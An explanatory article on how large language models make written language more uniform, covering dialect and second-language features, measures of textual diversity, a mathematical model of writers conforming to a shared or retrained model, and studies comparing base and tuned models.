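# How large language models make writing more alike, and what happens to dialects, second-language writing and fair grading

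## Variation within a language and how its loss is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now correct, polish and paraphrase a great deal of what people write, and they often change more than the mistakes. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives a sentence common in Indian office correspondence: "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest." A model turns it into "Please complete the task & respond promptly." The new version keeps the request and its urgency but drops "kindly", which in Indian English marks respect towards someone higher up, as well as the idiom "do the needful" and the emphatic "revert back".

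A single edit by a language model hardly matters, but researchers have begun to study what happens when hundreds of millions of people send their drafts through a handful of models. They ask whether written language becomes more uniform, whose habits of writing disappear, and what follows when teachers, employers and admissions offices judge the resulting writing.

### Dialects, registers and second languages

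A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or a social group, with its own words, grammar and pronunciation. Linguists use the term without judgement. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) attributes the distinction between languages and dialects mostly to society and politics. Speakers of different Chinese "dialects" cannot understand each other, while Swedes and Norwegians, who have separate "languages", generally can. A standard language is the variety that schools, publishers and offices teach and expect, such as Standard American English (SAE) in the United States.

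World Englishes are the established regional varieties of English in places such as India, Singapore and Nigeria. African American English (AAE) is a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Varieties of English share most of their features, and *Social Dialects*, a statement from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), points out that not all Black Americans speak AAE. A study that sorts writers by race has therefore not sorted them by dialect.

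Register is another kind of variation, which depends on the situation. The same person writes one way to a landlord and another way to a sister. Navneet and colleagues gave their models several instructions, and one was to make a text more professional and grammatically correct, which is partly a request to change its register. But "Kindly do the needful" is already professional in Indian English, so a model that replaces it in response to that instruction changes the dialect instead of the register.

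Linguists call a writer's first language the L1 and a language learned later the L2. When habits from one carry over to the other, linguists call it transfer, or cross-linguistic influence. According to *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026), even highly proficient speakers keep traces of their L1 in word choice, grammar and meaning.

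### Errors and features

Readers often take dialect features and L1 traces for mistakes. Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, uses the grammar of AAE to show why this is wrong for that dialect. An AAE speaker who asks "How you doin'?" is no more mistaken than a French speaker who calls London "Londres". AAE speakers can leave out "is" and "are" only when the verb is in the present tense, unstressed, not negative and not at the start of a clause. They don't shorten "What is it?" to "What it?" AAE also has a habitual "be". "He be singin'" means that he usually sings, so an editor who "corrects" it to "He is singing" changes the meaning.

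Uluslu and colleagues quote a learner with Hindi as L1 who wrote "most of learners searches online method". They class the faulty agreement and the missing article and preposition as errors. The same learner repeatedly introduces points with "As we know", which breaks no rule of English. Uluslu and colleagues think this habit may come from templates that some South Asian schools teach. An L1 trace need not be an error, and a tool that removed only errors would leave this phrase in place.

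The boundary between errors and established features is harder to draw in regional varieties. *A principled distinction between error and conventionalized innovation in African Englishes* proposes two tests for an established feature: grammatical stability, roughly whether people use the form in a regular way, and acceptability, whether the community takes it as normal. It adds that conventions may start out as errors, so a form's status can change over time. Navneet and colleagues count "discuss about" as a grammatical marker of World Englishes, but many English teachers would correct it. Any figure for how much dialect a model removes depends on whether such forms are counted as dialect or as errors.

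### How a model comes by its wording

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. They then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and on people's preferences among its answers, which is called preference tuning. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that prediction itself favours common phrasings, and that the training text already contains too much of some varieties and too little of others. But prediction alone need not favour common phrasings, since a model that drew its words in exact proportion to its training text would produce the Indian English phrase "do the needful" about as often as its sources do. Preference tuning is the other suspected cause of more uniform writing,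 because it pulls answers towards what a limited set of annotators like.

### A property of a population

Homogenisation is a fall in the variation between texts or writers in a population. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) uses the word similarly, to mean reduced diversity across many users' outputs, and notes that each output may get better at the same time.

Suppose a hundred people apply for a job. Some of their draft letters are stiff, some are rambling and a few are charming. Each applicant asks the same model for help and gets back a clearer letter, so none has a reason to return to the old draft. But the employer now has a hundred letters that make their points in the same order and close with the same phrase. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which shared help may make each writer easier to read while reducing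 the range of language across the population. It draws a parallel with work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that common algorithmic advice can benefit each person who follows it and still leave society worse off. An experiment by Doshi and Hauser offers related evidence about ideas. As *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises it, ideas from a model raised the quality of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

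A fall in variation is not always a loss. Few people would mind if written English became more uniform because spelling mistakes disappeared. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) describes a community's diversity as roughly the average rarity of its members, and argues that diversity is meaningful only once someone has specified which differences count. Researchers have chosen those differences in quite different ways, and their measures can disagree about the same texts.

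### The measures

Lexical diversity is the variety of the vocabulary in a text. The simplest measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so "the cat saw the dog" scores 0.8. The ratio drops as a text gets longer because common words keep coming back. A widely used correction, MTLD, is the average number of words a text runs before its ratio falls to a set level, which is 0.72 in the definition *PSI-Bench* (2026) gives.

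LLMs tend to score higher than people on this kind of measure. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave one essay question to 240 people, half of them L2 writers, and gave it thirty times to each of four ChatGPT models. The models' essays scored as more diverse on all six indices. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, tested eighteen newer models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat, and every model had a higher MTLD than human writing in all four. The emails and essays are the better evidence, because the human posts and chat messages average only about fourteen words and MTLD is unstable on very short texts. But *SlopBench* was built to measure repetition, and it also found that the same models reuse opening words and stock constructions when they attempt a task several times.

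Lexical diversity is measured within a single text, so texts can each score high and still be alike. A thousand copies of a richly worded essay would each score as high as the original. The measure can also miss differences between groups. Kendro and colleagues found no significant difference among their human writers by education or by L1 and L2 status, although some earlier studies had. If a measure doesn't distinguish two groups to begin with, it can't show that the difference between them has disappeared.

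The variance of a score comes closer to the definition of homogenisation, because it has to be calculated across many texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) scores each document on five features. Four measure vocabulary: the type-token ratio, the number of words that occur only once, and two indices of how evenly the text spreads its words. The fifth is the average distance between words that depend on each other grammatically. For its tests of rewriting, the paper averages the five into one complexity score per document and measures how much that score varies between documents. In three large collections of stories, local news and research abstracts, the average of these features rose after ChatGPT's release while their variance fell, meaning that the typical text used a more varied vocabulary but texts differed less in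 how varied they were.

The score does not capture which words a writer chose. Replacing "kindly" with "please" in a letter that contains neither word elsewhere leaves all five features unchanged. Some of the features also have a ceiling (a type-token ratio cannot exceed one), and scores may cluster near it regardless of how style has changed.

Other studies compare texts with each other directly. Many use a model to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), for example, compares each metaphor in a set with the average of all the others. A higher mean similarity indicates a less diverse set. Researchers can also look for repeated strings of words. *Standardizing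 the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting three such scores together because they measure largely different things. They are the rate at which long word sequences recur, the average overlap of each text with the rest (Self-BLEU), and the compression ratio, which shows how much a file-compression program can shrink the collection by storing its repetitions once.

Embeddings mix form with content, so two essays on the same question will have similar embeddings even if one is in Nigerian English and the other in SAE. Navneet and colleagues used embedding similarity to test whether a rewrite kept the meaning, and found it only weakly related to how many dialect markers the rewrite had removed. Embeddings built to capture style should do better, but *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) concedes that the ones it used may not be sensitive enough to differences between demographic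 groups, at least in small samples. String counts, by contrast, exaggerate small differences in wording, treating "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" as largely different.

Researchers can measure the loss of dialect by counting dialect markers, which are the words, constructions and politeness forms typical of a variety. Navneet and colleagues define an Identity Erasure Rate as the number of markers in the original minus the number in the output, divided by the number in the original. If an email with three markers keeps one, the rate is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. "Kindly do the needful & revert back" loses all three of its markers in the rewrite above, so its rate is 1.

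This is the most direct of the measures, but its accuracy depends on its list of markers. The researchers' list has 108 markers for Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English together, and they acknowledge that India alone has several Englishes. A marker that is not on the list can disappear without affecting the rate. A count can also record a success when a marker stays but loses its distinctive meaning. The researchers describe rewrites that keep the word "kindly" but reduce it to ordinary politeness.

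The last measure uses a classifier, a program that guesses which group a writer belongs to. A researcher checks whether its guesses get worse after the texts are rewritten. When the group is the writer's L1, the task is called native-language identification (NLI). This measure doesn't need a list of cues, because a good classifier picks up ones that nobody thought to write down.

A classifier's failures are hard to interpret. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers of author traits such as age and personality on original texts, then applied them to rewritten ones. A drop in accuracy shows that the old cues no longer work, but the groups may still be distinguishable, because a classifier trained on rewritten texts might find new cues. A correct guess doesn't prove that traces of the author's style survived, either. Uluslu and colleagues found that one of their models tended to answer "Spanish"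 when unsure, which may be why its accuracy for Spanish writers was still 48 per cent after paraphrasing. Topic can also reveal a writer's background, so they masked names, places and nationalities before the test.

### Differences within a group and between groups

Even a good measure of total variation does not show whose variation has been lost, because it combines differences within groups with differences between them. Suppose two writers in group A score 2 and 4 on a style measure, and two in group B score 6 and 8. Within-group variance is the average squared distance of the writers from their own group's mean. The group means are 3 and 7, and every writer is one point away, so this variance is 1. Between-group variance is the average squared distance of the group means from the overall mean of 5. Each is two points away, so this variance is 4. The total variance is the sum of the two,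 5.

After rewriting, group A scores 4 and 5, and group B scores 5 and 6.

| | Group A | Group B | Within-group variance | Between-group variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| After rewriting | 4, 5 | 5, 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| If everyone moved halfway to 5 | 3.5, 4.5 | 5.5, 6.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

Within-group variance has fallen by three quarters and between-group variance by almost 94 per cent, so the groups have converged even more than the individuals within them. The last row shows, for comparison, that both kinds of variance would fall by three quarters if a model pulled every writer halfway towards the overall mean. The extra loss in the second row comes from the groups themselves moving together. This makes the groups harder to tell apart. A cut-off at 5 sorts all four original writers correctly, but after rewriting, one writer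 from each group sits exactly on it.

You can't distinguish such cases from the total alone. If both groups had scores of 4 and 6, the total would also fall sharply, from 5 to 1, because the groups would no longer differ, though the writers within each group would vary as much as before. If one group's scores were 3 and 3 and the other's were 7 and 7, the total would fall only to 4. The groups would be as far apart as before, but the writers within each group would have identical scores.

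Variation in real data can be split in the same way. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compared academic writing from before LLMs across combinations of country and field. About 20 per cent of the variation in its word-based measure lay between fields, and the other 80 per cent between countries within a field. Both shares are differences between groups, so they don't measure how much individual authors differ. They suggest that a tool that moved all academic prose towards one style would remove much of the national difference too. The complexity variance of Sourati and colleagues is a total over all the documents in a collection, so any of the patterns above could accompany a fall in it.

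## A mathematical model of many writers sharing one language model

The total variation in a body of text can fall for several reasons, and a mathematical model can show the effect of each one separately. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, by Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, models a population of writers who repeatedly ask an LLM for help and let its wording influence their own. The paper compares three arrangements: a shared LLM that never changes, a shared LLM that its developer keeps retraining on its users' writing, and a separate, personalised LLM for each writer.

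### Style as a set of proportions

The theory describes a writer's style by how often the writer uses each of a list of linguistic features, such as words, constructions or ways of opening a sentence. The proportions add up to one, so a style is a probability distribution over the features. For writer number i:

- pᵢ is the writer's current style.
- rᵢ is the style the writer prefers, which stays fixed.
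- q is the LLM's style, meaning the proportions in its output for a given kind of prompt.
- λᵢ is the writer's conformity, from 0 (ignores the LLM's style) to 1 (adopts it completely).
- αᵢ is the speed at which the writer's style changes, also from 0 to 1.

At each step the writer aims for a compromise between the preferred style and the LLM's, and moves part of the way there:

new pᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) pᵢ + αᵢ [(1 − λᵢ) rᵢ + λᵢ q]

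Suppose a writer would naturally begin 60 per cent of requests with "kindly" and the rest with "please", while the LLM always writes "please". If the writer's conformity is 0.8, the target rate for "kindly" is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.12. The speed affects how quickly the writer approaches this target, but not the target itself. With a speed of 0.5, the writer covers half the remaining distance at each step, so the rate of "kindly" falls from 0.60 to 0.36, then 0.24, then 0.18, approaching 0.12.

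Averaging rules like this come from the study of how opinions spread. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) describes the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which the opinion a person expresses is a weighted average of their fixed innate opinion and the opinions their neighbours express. Thejaswi and colleagues replace the neighbours with an LLM.

They measure diversity as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of writers. To calculate it for two styles pᵢ and pⱼ, first take their average, x. Then

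JS(pᵢ, pⱼ) = ½ KL(pᵢ‖x) + ½ KL(pⱼ‖x)

where KL(p‖x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all features of p × ln(p/x). The result is zero for two identical styles and ln 2, about 0.69, for two styles with no feature in common.

### One LLM that never changes

If every writer had a conformity of 1, they would all move toward the same style, and diversity would shrink exponentially to zero at a rate set by the slowest writer. With lower conformity, each writer settles at (1 − λᵢ)rᵢ + λᵢq and some diversity remains.

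How much survives is easy to work out for two writers with the same conformity λ. Subtract one writer's final style from the other's and the LLM's style cancels:

pᵢ − pⱼ = (1 − λ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

At a conformity of 0.8, the two writers keep a fifth of their original difference. Further use of the LLM doesn't reduce this difference, because the writers' own preferences continue to counteract the LLM's influence. In this theory, the eventual loss of diversity depends on how strongly people conform, and how long they have used the LLM matters only until their writing stops changing.

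### An LLM retrained on its users' text

Now let the developer update the LLM at each step. It keeps a share β of its old style and takes the rest from the users' new text, in which writer i's text has weight wᵢ (the weights add up to one):

new q = βq + (1 − β) Σ wᵢpᵢ

As long as every writer's conformity is below 1, the writers and the LLM settle down together, with the LLM's style at

q* = Σ wᵢ(1 − λᵢ)rᵢ / (1 − Σ wᵢλᵢ)

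The LLM's original style does not appear in this formula, so the users' preferences alone determine the shared norm. Writers who conform less have more influence on the norm because more of their own style reaches the training data.

The difference between two equally conforming writers is still (1 − λ)(rᵢ − rⱼ), because q* cancels just as q did. Retraining therefore moves the norm without changing how much these writers differ from each other.

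Researchers have found that LLMs trained on their own output lose variety, an effect called model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains it with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a one in six chance that no 2 comes up. If you then reweight the die to match those rolls, it can never produce a 2 again. Rare words can vanish from an LLM in the same way. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that developers can limit this loss by keeping the original human text in the training data.

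Thejaswi and colleagues leave out model collapse. Their retrained LLM learns the exact average of its users' styles, with no sampling error, so it cannot lose a rare feature by chance. They show that feedback from users need not reduce diversity by itself, but real retraining could still reduce it through model collapse.

The result is exact when diversity is measured as the average squared difference between styles, but Jensen–Shannon divergence gives extra weight to differences in rare features. By that measure, two writers who use a feature at rates of 0.02 and 0.14 are nearly four times as far apart as two who use it at 0.44 and 0.56. Moving the norm can change the measured diversity even when every difference between writers stays the same.

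The other qualification is that writers must conform equally. When they don't, strong conformers gather around the norm while weak conformers stay near their own preferences, so the distance between them depends on where the norm is. In the paper's simulations, which gave writers random levels of conformity, diversity on a squared measure ended at about 0.083 with a fixed LLM and 0.067 with a retrained one. This is probably because the fixed LLM had a random style, often far from the average writer's, whereas retraining moved the norm to the middle of the population. If the fixed LLM's style had also been in the middle, there would probably have been little or no difference in diversity.

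### Personalised LLMs

In the personalised case every writer starts with a copy of the same LLM. Each copy then learns partly from its own user's text, with weight ρ, and partly from everybody's, with weight 1 − ρ. Two equally conforming writers now keep a larger share of their original difference:

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

If ρ is 0, this is the same as sharing one retrained LLM. If ρ is 1, the share is 1 and writers return fully to their preferred styles, because the LLM has learned to write like them. This holds however strongly they conform, short of completely. In simulations with 100 writers and ten features, diversity fell from about 0.175 to about 0.057 after 200 steps with ρ at 0, but only to about 0.171 with ρ at 1.

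### A majority and a minority

Thejaswi and colleagues' formulas also apply to dialect groups, although they do not divide their writers this way. As an invented example, suppose a majority, whose text makes up 0.9 of the training data, prefers to use some construction at a rate of 0.9. A minority, with the other 0.1 of the data, prefers a rate of 0.3. Everyone has a conformity of 0.8.

When writers share a retrained LLM and all conform equally, the norm is the weighted average of their preferences, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.84. The majority settles at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.84, or 0.852, and the minority at 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.84, or 0.732. The majority has moved by 0.048 and the minority by 0.432, nine times as far. Since both groups conform equally, the minority moves further only because the majority has nine times the weight in the norm.

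| | LLM's rate | Majority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred styles | – | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fixed LLM with the majority's style | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Retrained shared LLM | 0.84 | 0.852 | 0.732 | 0.12 |
| Personalised LLMs, ρ = 2/3 | varies by user | 0.866 | 0.609 | 0.257 |

Retraining helps the minority slightly here, because the LLM learns from some of its text, which lowers the norm from 0.9 to 0.84. But the gap between the groups stays at 0.12.

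Equal conformity also shrinks differences within groups and between groups in the same proportion. It therefore cannot explain a finding that groups have converged more than the individuals within them, as in the invented scores of the previous section, but unequal conformity could. Suppose the minority's conformity is 0.95, perhaps because employers penalise its dialect, while the majority's stays at 0.8. With a retrained LLM, the norm rises to 0.884, the majority settles at 0.887 and the minority at 0.855. The gap between the groups is now about 0.03, and the minority has moved more than forty times as far as the majority. The norm has moved closer to the majority because the minority, by conforming more, has put less of its own style into the training data.

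### The price of monoculture

In the results so far, how much writers conform to the LLM is set in advance. Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how much to conform, in the setting where the LLM is fixed. They assume, but don't measure, three motives: writing close to the LLM's style is easier for others to read and looks more polished (weight b), departing from one's preferred style is unpleasant (weight c), and standing out from other writers is valuable (weight θ).

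If the weights are the same for everyone, a self-interested writer chooses a conformity of

(b − θ) / (b − θ + c), or zero if b is no larger than θ.

The level that would give writers the highest total payoff is

(b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c), or zero if b is no larger than 2θ.

The second formula subtracts θ twice because the distance between two writers benefits both of them. A writer who moves towards the norm becomes less distinctive, and takes that into account. But the move also makes the other writers less distinctive, even those who refuse to conform, and the writer has no reason to count the others' loss.

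The price of monoculture is the diversity at the best level of conformity divided by the diversity at the level people choose, with diversity measured by squared differences. If b = 3 and c = θ = 1, writers choose a conformity of 2/3, although 1/2 would be best for them as a group. They therefore keep a third of their distinctiveness instead of half, and the ratio is (1/2)² / (1/3)², or 2.25. The ratio is 1 if nobody values distinctiveness, and it has no upper limit across possible populations because θ can be arbitrarily large relative to c.

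A high price may be less harmful than it sounds, because it measures lost diversity, not lost well-being. In the example, writers who choose their own level of conformity still get eight ninths of the largest gain in total payoff that conforming could bring them. But the calculation leaves out readers, and the true loss is larger if they also benefit from variety.

The idea comes from research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate, even though an independent evaluation of the remaining candidates might have found someone better. Under certain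 conditions, this loss outweighs the gain in accuracy, although each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved a limit on the loss of welfare. The people hired by self-interested firms have at least half the best possible total value, provided the rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. This doesn't conflict with the unlimited price of monoculture, because that is a ratio of diversity, not welfare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt one of the wider objections to shared algorithms, that monoculture makes it more likely for the same people to be rejected everywhere.

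"The price of monoculture" is hard to apply to dialects. Its formulas assume that each writer differs from the norm in a direction unrelated to anyone else's, but speakers of a dialect differ from it in much the same direction. An appendix shows that if two writers share a direction and one is already closer to the norm, further conformity by that writer makes the other more distinctive rather than less. The model's payoffs also rise with distance from every other writer, while someone who writes in a dialect may want to sound like its other speakers.

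### Fixed preferences and averaging

Diversity survives under a shared LLM only on the assumption that writers' preferred styles never change. If people gradually came to prefer whatever they had been writing lately, nothing would pull them back toward their original styles, and every writer who conforms even slightly would end up at the norm.

Some evidence suggests that preferences do shift. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. When asked which word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's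 in 63 per cent of trials.

Effects on writing may fade, however. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let a random subset of 211 undergraduates use AI for an essay. An AI detector flagged 22 percentage points more of those students' text than of the others'. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the difference was 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. But the students had used AI for only one session, and a detector could miss a change in a few favourite words. Neither experiment followed people through months of regular use, which is the situation the theory describes.

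The averaging rule is also open to doubt. It implies that, among writers with equal conformity, those furthest from the norm move the most. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) reaches a different conclusion by assuming that it takes effort to tell an AI what you want. People with common tastes accept its default output, which is already close to what they want. People with very unusual tastes find it easier to do the work themselves. People in between find the default just good enough to keep, so their output ends up furthest from their own taste.

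Retraining does reduce diversity in that theory. As the AI's output narrows, steering it towards an unusual style takes more effort, so more people accept the default and the next version is trained on even narrower text. Some diversity remains because people can still write without AI. The model by Thejaswi and colleagues doesn't produce this feedback loop because it keeps each writer's conformity constant.

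Real usage has also risen and fallen in a way that simple averaging with a fixed LLM cannot produce. Yakura and colleagues tracked "delve", a word that early versions of ChatGPT overused, in unscripted science and technology podcasts. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, its frequency was about 44 per cent above the level they estimate for a world without ChatGPT. It later fell to 15 per cent below that level. Speakers may have started avoiding the word because it had become known as a sign of AI, in which case they were moving away from the LLM's style. But OpenAI's later models also used "delve" less than people do, and speakers who averaged their habits with those models would also have ended up below the estimated level. In that case the averaging rule could still hold, but the LLM was neither fixed nor simply following its users. None of the three arrangements includes a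 developer who changes an LLM's style on purpose.

The paper's simulations cannot settle these questions, since their writers, features and preferences are all random numbers. Thejaswi and colleagues present the simulations as illustrations, not forecasts. The simulations also leave out coworkers, editors and everything else people read, and a simulated step does not correspond to a fixed number of days or months.

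### Telling the three cases apart

Researchers have found a fall in variance in published text, but this fits all three arrangements, so it can't show which one is at work. A better test would compare each writer's use of a feature before and after they began using an LLM. If everyone conforms equally, a plot of the later rates against the earlier ones is a straight line. The slope is the share of the original differences that remains, and the plotted line crosses the line of no change at the norm. The crossing point stays put if the LLM is fixed, but drifts towards the users' average if it is retrained. A curve in which writers at a middle distance from the norm shift the most would favour the theory of Castro and colleagues. The study would need a comparison group of people who don't use LLMs, because random error in the earlier rates also flattens the slope.

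However, the plot cannot show whether the LLMs are personalised. A slope of 0.43 could come from personalised LLMs and a conformity of 0.8, as in the last row of the table, or from a shared LLM and a conformity of 0.57. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test the LLMs themselves. They could send the same prompts from many users' accounts and check whether the answers differ in style and resemble each user's own writing. Repeating the prompts on successive versions would show whether the LLM's style is constant, is moving towards that of its users, or is moving in another direction because its developer has changed it.

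## Tests of text that models write from scratch

To find an LLM's own style, researchers give it a writing task with no draft and compare the result with what people wrote for the same task. Most people who use an LLM bring a draft or edit its output, so their own words limit how far the text can drift. These tests therefore measure only the style an LLM pulls its users towards (q in the theory above). Measuring how far users move takes experiments with people who write alongside an LLM.

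### Model and human text on the same task

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, gave twelve models the headlines and first three words of New York Times articles and had them write the opening paragraphs. A computer grammar of English then identified the constructions in each sentence. The researchers measured diversity with the Shannon index, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of construction i. The index is low when a few constructions account for most uses and high when many constructions are used equally often.

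The journalists scored higher on the index than all twelve models. About a third of their sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for the six newer models, which also used fewer names, dates and quantities. Part of this gap may come from the task, because the models had only a headline to work from and nobody to quote. The index also compares one model with a whole newspaper staff. That comparison is relevant when many writers use the same model, but it doesn't show that a model is less varied than a single journalist.

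LLM writing can have a more varied vocabulary than human writing within single texts but a less varied one across many. Kendro and colleagues found that single LLM texts tend to repeat fewer words than human ones. Asking for a human style can widen the difference. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a model told to make machine text "sound more human" raised its verb diversity from 0.77 to 0.92, while human text scored 0.57. But *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared whole collections and found that people used a wider range of words and phrases than LLMs did. Both results can be true if every LLM text avoids repetition by drawing on the same alternatives.

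In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of British texts from many genres, asked them to continue in the same style, and compared the results with the human authors' own continuations. They scored the texts on six established dimensions of style, such as how conversational or how narrative the writing is. Most models shifted towards dense informational prose and towards spelling out what a text refers to. These are shifts in the average, which can happen without the texts becoming more alike. But some continuations by the chat version of Llama 3.1 had nearly identical scores on two dimensions.

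Models also differ from each other. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) asked six LLMs to imitate individual reviewers, and the generated reviews still clustered by LLM. If people use different models, their writing should therefore keep some variation that it would lose if they all used the same one.

The evidence is weaker for a well-known claim that different models write alike. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, and called the pattern an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, and the answers also included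 dozens of rarer images.

Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, so their study can't show whether people would have chosen the river less often. They also treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers with different ideas also pass that threshold, because they respond to the same prompt. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt explains only part of their similarity.

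### How training and sampling could narrow style

Suppose that, in an LLM's training text, a certain kind of request begins with "please" nine times out of ten and with "kindly" once. Based on these frequencies alone, an LLM that has learned them perfectly would give the words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. But a prompt in Standard American English is mostly followed by more Standard American English, so after such a prompt "kindly" may get much less than 0.1 unless something in the prompt suggests an Indian writer.

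Fine-tuning on example answers can narrow style further. If the examples come from a few writers or a few other LLMs, the model learns to write like them.

Preference tuning comes next. People choose between pairs of answers, and developers often train a second program, a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. They then adjust the LLM to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard formulation, the best compromise is

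new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. Say annotators prefer "please" only 55 per cent of the time. The difference is then ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. If β is 0.1, the odds of "please" against "kindly" rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, from 9 to 1 to about 67 to 1. "Kindly" drops from 10 per cent of requests to 1.5 per cent, although the annotators were almost evenly split. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, aims for the same result without a separate reward model.

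Sampling is the last step. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.6, the original 10 per cent for "kindly" becomes 2.5 per cent, and at 0 the word never appears. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely words needed to reach a chosen share of the probability. If that share is 0.9, "please" reaches it alone and "kindly" is dropped. The effects of tuning and sampling compound, so after the preference tuning in the example, a temperature of 0.6 would leave "kindly" in about one request in 1,100.

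### Base models and their tuned versions

A base model has had only pretraining. The developers of Olmo 3 also published their model after every later stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used these versions in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to measure how much diversity was lost at each stage. They compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt and measuring diversity as the average embedding distance between those answers. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

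| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (examples from two models) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (examples from more sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the two versions that went through both stages, fine-tuning on examples reduced diversity more than preference tuning did. The source of the examples seems to matter, since Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some diversity when it was trained on a broader set. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

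Most of this loss is in meaning. In story writing, the embedding distance between answers fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Think's stories were more alike, but their wording was more varied. The base model's low wording score may partly reflect the test's temperature of 0.6. The model's developers recommend 1.0, and base models can repeat themselves at low temperatures.

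Other tests did find a loss of variety in wording. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) had base models and their tuned versions continue Reddit conversations. The tuned models' continuations shared more word sequences with each other than the base models' did. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) drew ten answers per prompt from four stages of an earlier model, OLMo 2. Diversity fell at every stage, and a measure of wording showed the same decline when the answers had similar lengths.

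The evidence on grammar is more consistent. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), Guo and colleagues found that instruction tuning tended to increase the variety of words but reduce the variety of syntax. In the news experiment by Gude and colleagues, the six newer models, all instruction-tuned, used a narrower range of constructions than the six older ones, which were all base models. The two groups also differed in their training data and prompts.

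Milička and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1. In English, the base version came closer to the human style than any other model they tested, and the chat version did worse. Reinhart and colleagues saw a similar difference. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), they found that tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "killing all on board", two to five times as often as people, while base Llama models wrote more like people.

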